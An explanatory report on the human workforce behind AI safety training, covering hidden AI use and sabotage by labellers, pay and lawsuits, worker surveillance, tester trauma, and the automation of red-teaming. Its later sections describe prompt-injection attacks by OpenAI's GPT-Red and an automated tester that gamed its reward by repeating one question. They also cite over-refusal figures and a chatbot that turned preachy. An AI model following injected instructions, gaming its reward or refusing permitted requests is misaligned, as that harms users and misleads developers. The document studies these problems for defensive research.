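*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how often crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. In June 2023 the researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise abstracts from a medical journal. They collected 46 summaries from 44 people and estimated that workers had used a language model for between 33% and 46% of them. The range reflects different confidence thresholds for the detection software. Because there were so few summaries, the statistical uncertainty is wider, from 20% to 61%.

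The researchers chose summary writing partly because it was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they were careful not to extend the result to other kinds of work. Choosing the better of two replies takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers gain less by having a chatbot do it. But someone who must also explain each choice in writing has much the same temptation to use a chatbot as the workers who wrote summaries.

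By 2026, vendors had explicitly banned AI use and were dismissing people for it. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs this way. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Contractors post examples in work Slack channels and ask whether they are AI, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes. Another admitted to using AI because they "just needed a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

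These accounts are anonymous, and neither OpenAI nor Mercor has published how many people it has caught using AI. Such a count would be a poor guide to how many people use it, because it would miss those who hide it well.

When testers copy labels from a chatbot, their errors are no longer independent. This is a larger problem than the quality of each label, since a chatbot's label is not necessarily worse than a tired person's. If ten testers consult the same chatbot, the developer pays for ten opinions and gets roughly one. A majority vote will then confirm the chatbot's mistakes, and agreement between testers will be high even where the labels are wrong.

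### Random choices and sabotage

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. The contractor admitted to sometimes giving the work "zero attention" and choosing at random, and sometimes picking the worst reply to sabotage the training. The contractor was unsure how much difference this made, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

A rough calculation suggests that the contractor's doubts were reasonable, at least when the bad labels are spread thinly. In the study by Bai and colleagues, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data, so each supplied about 4% on average. Suppose one of them chose at random while everyone else picked the better reply 90% of the time. The better reply would then win 88.4% of comparisons. If that person instead always chose the opposite of what the others would have chosen, the better reply would win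 86.8%. Sabotage does twice as much damage as random clicking, but neither would change which reply the reward model scores higher.

Bad labels do more harm when they are concentrated on one rule or subject. Glaese and colleagues had 284 ratings for Sparrow's rule against sexual aggression, and only about 13% of them, or roughly 37, recorded a violation. One dishonest person who had handled half of those could have taught the reward model that the rule hardly mattered. Someone who reversed their labels on one subject but worked honestly otherwise would be hard to catch, because their overall agreement with other raters would stay high.

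### Checks and their weaknesses

Developers can mix in known-answer items, which are conversations whose correct label they already know. In a test of 20 yes-or-no items with a pass mark of 15, someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of passing. But someone who is right 80% of the time will fail about one test in five, so failing a single short test is a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

If only 8% of the test conversations contain violations, as in the example above, a teacher who clears everything without reading will score 92%. On a test with equal numbers of violations and harmless conversations, the same teacher would score only 50%, which would reveal the problem.

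The items also need answers that nobody would seriously dispute, as in Sparrow's tests, so they are easier than the work itself. They show whether a person is paying attention, but are a poor measure of how the person handles borderline cases. A teacher who secretly uses a chatbot will probably pass them easily.

A quality-control department re-evaluated the BeaverTails crowdworkers' labels and stayed in regular contact with the researchers. Crowdworkers could also flag safety labels they thought were wrong, and the research team then corrected any comparisons that depended on those labels.

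Checking everything roughly doubles the cost of labelling, so developers may check only a sample. If a teacher cheats on 10 tasks out of 100 and a reviewer reads 5 of the 100 at random, the reviewer has a 42% chance of seeing at least one of the 10, and still has to recognise it. Reviewers who learned from the same guide as the teachers also tend to misread it in the same ways, and a reviewer who can see the first verdict may go along with it.

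DICES raters took a median of 120 seconds to answer all the questions about a conversation. For each rater, Aroyo and colleagues counted how many conversations took less than half, a third and a quarter of that time. A rater who is regularly that fast is probably not reading. But raters also speed up with experience, and some conversations are easy to judge. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects treat very fast work as a warning sign, but a cheat who knows this can get a verdict from a chatbot in seconds and wait before submitting it.

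Veselovsky and colleagues logged what workers typed and pasted. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but by the stricter estimate only 15 of those 41 were written by AI. Many workers had copied phrases from the abstract they were summarising. Pasting was a stronger sign of AI use when the text did not come from the abstract. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with it, the software classified 10 as AI-written. A log like this cannot detect a worker who reads a chatbot's verdict on a phone and clicks the same option.

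In the 2023 study, the researchers had ChatGPT write ten summaries, and GPTZero, a general-purpose AI detector, recognised only six of the ten. A detector they trained for this one summarising task was right 97% to 99% of the time in tests. Training it required examples that were certainly written by humans, which the researchers had from a study that predated ChatGPT. A vendor in 2026 would find such examples harder to get and would have to detect text from many models.

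Under the instructions that Cox saw, reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other detector, because such tools "are not reliable". They must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", including repeated words and punctuation typical of AI. They may not tell the contractor why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The secrecy makes sense, but it means that a contractor whose natural style is stiff or repetitive can't answer the charge, and that nobody outside the project can check how often reviewers are wrong. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, not even Grammarly or translation software.

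Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by reading samples of their conversations, not by checking whether their labels agreed with anyone else's. They kept working with people who wrote well and varied their subjects, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. This was quick, and it avoided removing people for holding unusual opinions. But the researchers never tested the theory directly, and the crowdworkers' low agreement with them is some reason to doubt it. The check would also be much less useful today, because anyone with a chatbot can produce fluent and varied conversations.

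## Pay, contracts and psychological harm

Pay for the people who train chatbots ranges from less than $2 an hour to more than $100. It depends mainly on where they live, who hired them and whether developers need their profession. Most published figures cover wider groups of data workers, who label text and images or rate replies, not just people who probe chatbots.

Two sources cover hourly earnings in detail. Perrigo (2023) investigated a team in Nairobi for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) presents a survey of US workers by the campaign group TechEquity and a branch of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union. The AFP report in Dawn adds rates for other countries and for specialists.

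| Work | Where and when | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling text for a toxicity filter | Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | Perrigo |
| Attacking a chatbot | US, published 2022 | $15 to $19 an hour, at two sets of conversations an hour | Ganguli and colleagues |
| Data work of various kinds | US, 2025 | $15 an hour (median) | CWA |
| Small labelling tasks | Colombia, 2025 | 5 to 25 cents a task | Dawn |
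| Specialist work for Outlier | Advertised in 2025 | $30 to $50 an hour | Dawn |
| Professional work through sites such as Mercor | 2026 | $100 an hour or more for some | Malone |

Of these groups, only Anthropic's attackers certainly spent their paid time probing.

Rates per task are hard to compare with hourly rates. To earn $15 an hour, Oskarina Fuentes, who works for five platforms from Medellín, would have to finish 60 tasks an hour at 25 cents each, or 300 at 5 cents. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of a Kenyan association of data labellers, compared the rates at Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks to "modern slavery". According to Dawn, Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. But SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, says workers in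 the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI reported earning less than the legal minimum. Scale AI and the workers may disagree partly about which hours count as work.

GIZ (2026), the German development agency, links poor working conditions in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa to scarce jobs, high youth unemployment and weak regulation. Specialists can ask for higher pay, but they earn the advertised rate only when there is work. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center analysed thousands of job postings from the vendor Mindrift, many for "AI tutors", and found that they came with no promise of work. It concluded that vendors use their pools of registered workers to help win contracts from technology companies.

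### Labelling toxic text in Kenya

The workers in Perrigo's investigation labelled text rather than probing a chatbot. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen Sama employees labelled them for sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that detects toxic text, and later built the filter into ChatGPT. The case is relevant to probing because these workers read the kinds of material that testers try to draw out of a chatbot, and because OpenAI left their care to a vendor.

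OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Most of the labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 of that, including a bonus for handling explicit material. The senior staff who checked their labels could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, and said that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders.

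Sama and its employees also disagreed about the pace of work. Three employees said the company expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. Labellers would have about two minutes per passage at 250 and nearly eight at 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words.

All four employees whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene of abuse he had read. They were entitled to counselling, but said the sessions were unhelpful and that pressure to be productive made them rare. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, for groups or individuals. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said its "previous understanding" was that workers could refuse any task without penalty. That wording suggests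 OpenAI had relied on Sama's assurances instead of checking.

### Unpaid time in the United States

CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 people in depth. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

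Two-thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who earns the median wage for 29 hours and waits another three without pay earns about $13.60 an hour when the waiting is counted. With eight hours of waiting, it's about $11.80.

Many employers also set an estimated time for each task. More than half of the workers with such estimates thought the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained enough to do. A developer that buys these labels therefore gets some from people who were rushed or didn't know how to do the work, in addition to errors from unclear rules or cheating. The researchers list sudden loss of access to work, low wages, waiting and unpaid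 training among the reasons workers struggle to make ends meet.

The sample was small, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond because a union that wants to organise these workers helped run the survey. The survey also covered many kinds of data work, including rating Google's search results. The percentages are better evidence that these problems exist in US data work than of how common each one is among people who probe chatbots.

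### Why people take the work

Lílian, a Brazilian worker, quit a job outside the home because combining it with looking after her young daughter had become a "nightmare". She learned from a TikTok video that she could train AI online, and after a month of trying she passed the tests to work for the vendor Appen, the Pulitzer Center reports. Others want extra income. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton, who answered an advert for Outlier shortly before starting a PhD in literature. Even the union's survey has a section on how workers value flexible and accessible work.

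The vendor Scale AI says data-work platforms offer flexible earnings to people "who choose when and how much they work", according to Tech Policy Press. Appen, another vendor, says it introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers its workers counselling and wellness programmes.

Ending bad work can also hurt the people who do it. Sama cancelled its contracts with OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, and human resources staff told employees that the company did not want to expose them to such content again. The employees answered that the work was how they provided for their families. Most of them moved to lower-paid projects without the monthly bonus of about $70, and others lost their jobs. Four employees said their managers gave another reason for the cancellation, TIME's investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Sama told TIME it left because OpenAI had started asking for images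 in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images.

These accounts are good evidence that people can prefer the work to their alternatives. They don't show whether the pay is fair or the precautions adequate, since someone with few choices may accept a job even if the vendor could make it much safer at little extra cost. The flexibility is also limited, because a teacher can choose when to log in but the vendor decides whether any work is available.

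### Contractors under close supervision

Outlier classifies its workers as independent contractors and, according to lawsuits, so do Surge AI and Mercor. In California, independent contractors lack employees' rights to the minimum wage, overtime pay, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses. Sama's workers had poor conditions even though they were employees.

Many contracts also limit what workers can say and do. CWA reports that workers fear breaking non-disclosure agreements if they organise or speak publicly about their conditions. SOMO, citing Intercept Brasil, reports that one platform Google used required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* adds that vendors often don't tell workers who the labels are for. Workers with a complaint may therefore not know which developer to send it to.

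California uses what lawyers call the ABC test to decide whether someone is really a contractor. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove all three of these points:

- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice.
- **B.** The work falls outside the company's usual business.
- **C.** The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

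A vendor that sells labels will struggle to pass this test because it must prove that labelling falls outside its business. The first point is also difficult to prove for a vendor that takes quality seriously. Developers want everyone to apply a policy in the same way, so they issue long guides, correct people's interpretations, send reviewers to check the results and sometimes time each task. These practices may improve the labels, but they are also evidence of control.

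### The lawsuits

Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued the company in December 2024. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, he alleged that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, that Scale AI cut their pay when tasks ran longer than its estimates, and that it moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale AI disputed his claims.

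The parties settled before trial for $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has given preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees in similar cases, suggests thousands of workers had claims. If there were 10,000, they would receive an average of $1,250 each before lawyers' fees. Scale AI did not admit liability, so the settlement does not establish whether its contributors were legally employees.

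Another former worker claimed, according to Gazetteer SF, that Scale AI's software did not count time spent in meetings and on phone calls, and that she had no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale AI but dropped the case.

In January 2025, Outlier workers filed a separate lawsuit over psychological harm, saying they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate safeguards. Workers in the US cases said they had to discuss questions with a chatbot such as how to commit suicide and how to poison a person. In October 2025, Scale AI declined to comment on the ongoing cases but told AFP that it always warns workers before sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. The wage settlement that King & Siegel describes does not resolve whether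 those measures were adequate.

Surge AI faces a claim much like McKinney's. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that a worker sued in a California state court on May 20, 2025, over the classification of annotators who work on projects for clients including Meta and OpenAI. The suit alleges that Surge AI deliberately misclassified them as contractors and gained a "major windfall in labor costs". Clarkson Law Firm's *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action* explains that the worker sued for himself and the other annotators. The case is a proposed class action, so a judge must approve the class before the worker can represent the others at trial.

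The most recent suit, filed in a federal court in Texas on May 8, 2026, accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, according to Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*.

### Monitoring and the complaints in Europe

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* accuses the company of violating workers' right to data protection by tracking them extensively while they work and forcing them through invasive biometric checks to earn money. The French legal group Intérêt à Agir, the research programme DiPLab and the technical investigators Reversing.Works worked with noyb on the case. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist at DiPLab,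 said the system "only thrives because of its deliberate lack of transparency".

Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that each complaint represents one worker and makes the same three claims under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The claims are that Outlier placed advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, put workers through repeated identity checks by a company called Persona, and failed to answer when workers asked for their own data. A single national authority would normally lead such a case, but Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so each worker complained in their home country.

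EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that one complaint describes a recording of a worker's network traffic on May 22, 2026, which showed connections to trackers from LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. According to the article, another complaint alleges that one tool logged cursor movements and typing, with network requests every few seconds. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks a person is working on. That could matter more to a tester whose tasks concern self-harm or extremism. Facebook's owner, Meta, is also a Scale AI customer and bought 49% of the company in June 2025.

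Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices and requires consent for them, and that it needs the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November.

The company has reason to worry about fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, with adverts showing screenshots of an Outlier dashboard. If someone buys an account, the person writing the labels is not the one who passed the screening test. An identity check addresses that problem, but it's harder to see why preventing fraud would require a social network's advertising tracker.

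Outlier also has a separate tool that records screens on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the tool, based on the company's August 2026 notice. It captures the screen about once a minute, can sometimes record video, and can pick up other tabs, notifications and personal content. Outlier deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days, with some exceptions. After an automated detection, Outlier can suspend an account or withhold pay, in severe cases on the basis of a single capture.

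Scale AI says that workers switch on this tool themselves. If they refuse, they keep access to other projects but can't start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it. The notice states that Scale AI relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal ground for screen monitoring under the GDPR. This ground requires weighing a company's needs against people's rights. It seems more realistic than consent, because European guidance says consent must be freely given, and a worker who would lose the session by refusing can hardly consent freely.

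### New rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses both contractor status and monitoring. Member states have until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. It requires each country to presume that platform workers are employees when the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. As in California, the company then has to prove otherwise.

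Some of the directive's rules also protect genuine contractors. Platforms must tell people how automated systems monitor and assess them. Any decision to suspend or close an account must be made by a human, and the worker can get written reasons and ask for a review. An automated suspension after one screen capture would be hard to reconcile with these rules. The limits on biometric checks are weaker. Platforms may not identify someone by searching a database of other people's biometric data, but the directive does not rule out comparing a worker's selfie with their own identity card. It may therefore not end the checks described in noyb's complaints.

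*Worker data rights and the limits of the GDPR* points out that platform workers now have stronger data rights than ordinary employees because the directive covers only them, so it matters whether AI teaching counts as platform work. EnCOre (2024), a research project on people who do small online data tasks, argued that this work is platform work and that its workers had been forgotten in a debate about drivers and couriers. The directive covers work done entirely online. It probably applies to a site like Outlier, which distributes and monitors tasks through software, but probably not to an employee who probes chatbots in a contracting firm's office.

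A directive generally binds private companies through the national laws that implement it. If a government misses the deadline for passing them, workers may have to wait for these rights. Most of the workers in the pay table live outside the EU and gain nothing from the directive directly.

A global standard would reach further. ILAW Network's *Lost in a Crowd* (2025), a report by labour lawyers on how online workers lose their rights, lists a standard proposed at the International Labour Organization (ILO) as one way forward. The ILO, a United Nations agency, scheduled the final negotiations on a platform-work convention for June 2026. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them and normally come into force a year after the first two ratifications, so a convention adopted at that meeting could not yet have bound any country by December 2026.

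### The strain of writing harmful requests

Unlike content moderators, who read harmful material that other people have produced, testers have to write some of it themselves. To find out whether a chatbot will encourage an eating disorder, a tester may have to write as someone who wants encouragement, make the story convincing and push harder when the model declines. If the tester succeeds, the model answers with harmful text addressed to the character the tester is playing.

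*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the skill testers need an "antagonistic imagination". Some testers also have to research a hateful group so that they can imitate its members. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues (2025) argue that this adversarial interaction causes harms of its own, and that testers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety problem. Employers can blur images or shorten shifts for content moderators, but neither measure helps much when a tester has to invent the request.

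There is little direct evidence of how often testers suffer lasting harm. At the end of 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* found little empirical research on the psychological effects of the work and drew on studies of content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The comparison is reasonable but inexact, because moderators often watch recordings of real violence, while testers mostly read text generated by a model. But testers, unlike moderators, have to think of the violence themselves.

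Anthropic and DeepMind both surveyed participants in their projects about their well-being. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported that people generally enjoyed the work and did not suffer strong negative emotions. This result is reassuring but limited. People who found the work upsetting could leave, which would skew the survey toward those who didn't. Questions about how a task feels also can't detect distress that appears months later. Anthropic's testers chose their own topics, so they could avoid the ones that hurt them most, unlike a contractor with an assigned subject and a quota.

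### Protections in use and protections only proposed

Sparrow's testers could skip rules they found upsetting, though this somewhat harmed the training data. Anthropic's reviewers had a group chat for support. Scale AI says it gives workers warnings, the right to stop and a hotline.

Developers and vendors have used all of these protections, but neither the Sparrow project nor Anthropic's compared people who had a particular safeguard with similar people who did not. Their surveys describe how people felt with several safeguards in place at once, so they can't show which ones helped. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by giving a randomly chosen half of its testers an extra safeguard, such as a short conversation with a colleague after each session, and asking all of its testers how they feel that evening and again some months later.

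Pendse and colleagues looked for further protections in other professions with similar strain. They compared testers with actors, mental health professionals, conflict photographers and content moderators, and considered how to adapt each profession's safeguards. Therapists, for example, discuss difficult cases with a supervisor, and actors can use a routine to leave a disturbing role behind after a performance. The comparison with actors seems especially apt for a tester who has spent an hour posing as a suicidal teenager. These measures are still only recommendations for testers.

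STAR's results favoured having members of a targeted group read the hate speech conversations, but this gives the most hurtful material to the people it is about. A developer can at least spare them from writing the attacks, since STAR found no clear benefit from having group members write them.

How testers are paid determines whether they can afford to use a right to stop. Sparrow's testers were paid for their time, so skipping a rule did not have to reduce their pay. A contractor paid by the task may lose the fee for an abandoned conversation and then wait unpaid for another. Sama's labellers depended on a monthly bonus for explicit content, and their income fell when that work ended.

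## Which parts of the work AI systems have taken over

The most direct way to spare testers the strain of writing harmful requests is to have a model write them. Developers have tried this since at least 2022, and have also looked for ways to automate judging replies and assigning rewards. Their published reasons are mostly speed and cost.

### Writing the probes

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to test another, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Given the prompt "List of questions to ask someone:", the testing model wrote half a million different questions. A classifier flagged the chatbot's answers to 18,444 of them, about 3.7%, as offensive. The classifier still relied on human judgement, because the researchers had trained it on crowdworkers' labels from a 2021 study by Jing Xu and colleagues.

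To get harder questions, the researchers trained the testing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the classifier found an answer offensive. Its success rate rose to over 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if it were invisible, so the training rewarded the testing model for repeating that question. A developer would get thousands of examples of one weakness, much as it would from human testers paid a bonus per violation.

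OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes automated testers that tend either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that don't work. OpenAI addressed this by having a more capable model generate varied goals for the tester and judge whether the tester had reached them. Other groups reward a tester for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the variety of attacks alongside their success rate, because a tester can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

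The largest published effort is OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an automated tester that took as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. It mainly attacks through prompt injection, planting instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI trained the tester alongside a group of defending models, rewarding the tester for causing failures and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the tester had to find other attacks. Human testers and developers go through the same cycle, but each round takes them days or weeks. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

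### Judging the replies

Perez and colleagues' classifier imitated earlier human judgements, but in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers used no human judgements of harm. They gave probes to a model trained only to be helpful, which often gave harmful answers. They then had the model criticise each answer according to one of 16 written principles, picked at random, and rewrite it. They repeated this up to four times for each probe and fine-tuned another model on the rewritten answers.

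Next they replaced the human preference labels for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each probe, and a separate model answered a multiple-choice question about which reply better fitted a principle. The researchers used the probabilities it gave the two replies as the label. If it gave reply A 70%, the reward model learned to predict 70% rather than a clear win for A. These labels preserve uncertainty, which Sparrow's developers lost when they discarded "unsure" ratings. However, when the judging model reasoned in writing first, it usually gave one reply close to 100%. The researchers got better results by limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

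The reward model was still trained on human comparisons for helpfulness (135,296 of them), along with 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the 182,831 probes used at this point, and a model had written the rest by imitating examples. For reinforcement learning, the researchers added 491,142 more model-written probes, which reduced the human-written share from 23% to about 6%.

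Crowdworkers then compared the finished chatbot with one trained on human harm labels and found the finished chatbot more harmless. But they had been told to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, whereas the older labels had rewarded evasion. This put the chatbot trained on those labels at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't show that the AI judge was better than the people it replaced.

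AI feedback lets a developer quickly revise the behavior it trains a model for. When the researchers trained the chatbot too long, it became preachy and told people who sent it hostile questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, and they did not have to pay people to relabel anything.

### Turning a policy into yes-or-no statements

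Mu and colleagues wanted a model to apply rules as specific as those in a labelling guide. They had noticed that models judge narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, more accurately than they judge a whole reply against a long policy. Their method, called rule-based rewards, has six steps:

1. Researchers split the policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "criticises the user".
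2. For each kind of request, they specify which statements should be true. A good answer to a request for malware apologises and refuses without criticising the user.
3. A grader, which is another language model, reads the conversation and decides whether each statement is true. The software records the probability it gives to "yes".
4. Researchers label a small set of replies by hand, compare the grader's answers with their own, and reword its instructions until it makes few mistakes.
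5. A model writes four replies of known quality to each training request. For a request it should refuse, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with forbidden content.
6. A short program finds a weight for each grade so that the better replies get higher rewards.

The reward for a reply is

R = H + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

H is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human helpfulness labels. Each g is a grade between 0 and 1, and each w is its weight. OpenAI used between 18 and 23 grades, depending on the kind of request. To find the weights, the program takes pairs of replies and reduces this loss:

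loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1.

Suppose a user asks for malware. One reply refuses briefly, and another refuses and calls the user a criminal. The helpfulness model gives the brief refusal 0.2 and the critical refusal 0.6. The grader then scores each reply on whether it apologises, refuses and criticises the user, and these scores are weighted by 0.5, 1.0 and −1.5. The brief refusal scores 0.95, 0.98 and 0.03, which adds 1.41 and brings its reward to 1.61. The critical refusal scores 0.90, 0.97 and 0.92, which adds only 0.04, for a reward of 0.64. The brief refusal's reward is 0.97 higher and the loss is 0.03, so the weights need very little further adjustment.

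The program has so few weights to fit that it runs on a laptop in minutes. The researchers labelled only 518 replies, but each required a judgement on every relevant statement, which made thousands of judgements in all. For comparison, experienced annotators rated four replies to each of about 6,700 requests, or roughly 27,000 replies. The researchers trained a second chatbot with those ratings and a third with no safety data. Researchers then judged the three chatbots' replies without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

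| Training | Replies free of forbidden content | Allowed requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights forbidden content and needless refusals equally. The chatbot with no safety training scores higher than the one trained on human safety labels. A developer more worried about forbidden content could reasonably prefer the chatbot trained on human labels, which produced none in this test. That chatbot also did better than the one trained with rule-based rewards in a separate test on 790 unsafe requests from a public collection of chats. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged about 1.2% of replies from the chatbot trained on human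 labels and 4.8% of those from the one trained with rule-based rewards.

Some of the over-refusal may come from the gap in OpenAI's labelling instructions, even though the researchers repaired the data before this comparison. Adding the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on those labels cut over-refusal by about 16 percentage points in a medium-sized chatbot, so developers can use both.

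The method needs a strong grader. The largest model tested judged individual statements correctly about 93.6% of the time, while the smallest did so 43.8% of the time, worse than a coin toss. If errors were independent, even the largest model would get all five statements right in a five-statement verdict only about 72% of the time. The software also had to classify each request by the kind of response it called for. When it classified a request as one the chatbot should comply with, human labellers agreed 85% of the time.

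### Training on the text of the policy

A chatbot trained with rule-based rewards or people's labels is never given the policy itself and learns the rules only indirectly, from which replies score well. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes a way to teach the policy's text to a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers.

The researchers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They put the relevant part of the policy before a request and have the model reason and then answer. A reward model that can also read the policy filters out poor results. The researchers then delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so it learns to recall and apply the rule without being shown it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with the same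 reward model supplying a score.

This training does not require people to label answers. In the earlier case of the patient with blood-pressure tablets, a model trained this way could recall both the ban on changing a dose and the exception for general information. It might then explain what the tablets do but decline to approve taking half a dose. A model trained only on labels could refuse both requests.

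OpenAI reports that o1, the first model it trained this way, handled jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 was the only reasoning model of the four, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy text contributed. The general approach still spread, and *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) says reasoning models are commonly trained with automated rewards that check answers against a safety specification.

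### Human and automated testers compared

Perez and colleagues compared questions from a model they had trained as a tester with 2,598 that crowdworkers had written to start conversations in Xu's study. One version of the model, trained to stay closer to its starting point, wrote questions that were about as varied as the crowdworkers' and about as likely to get an offensive answer. The model had an advantage because it had been trained against the chatbot under test, while the crowdworkers had written for other chatbots. The classifier that scored the results had also supplied the reward used to train the model.

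About 36% of the crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from models trained as testers and 2.3% of those from the model without that training. The models were better at finding innocent questions that an ordinary user might well ask but that drew bad answers.

The gap was much wider in OpenAI's comparison from July 2026. People and GPT‑Red separately attacked GPT-5.1 by prompt injection in the same scenarios, none of which GPT‑Red had trained on. GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of them and the people in 13%. This is strong evidence about prompt injection, where it is easy to check whether an attack succeeded, for example whether an agent sent a private file to a stranger. It is weaker evidence about rules such as Sparrow's on financial advice, where the tester first has to recognise a violation.

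OpenAI does not report how many attempts each side made or what they cost. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why both matter. Entrants in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so their average result is a poor measure of what a skilled person can do. Automated testers often make orders of magnitude more attempts, so success per attempt is a poor measure too. If people succeed in 10 of 100 attempts and a program in 100 of 100,000, the program's success rate is a hundred times lower, but it has found ten times as many failures. A fairer test would give both sides the same budget and count the different failures each found. Perez and colleagues did not do this either.

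Automation has other practical advantages. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) says that manual testing finds high-value failures but covers only a small part of the possible prompts and is hard to reproduce. A program can repeat the same test on every new model, and it can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which automated attackers hold long conversations with the model, adjust to its answers and try many times. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. Developers can seldom afford to pay people to test a model that persistently.

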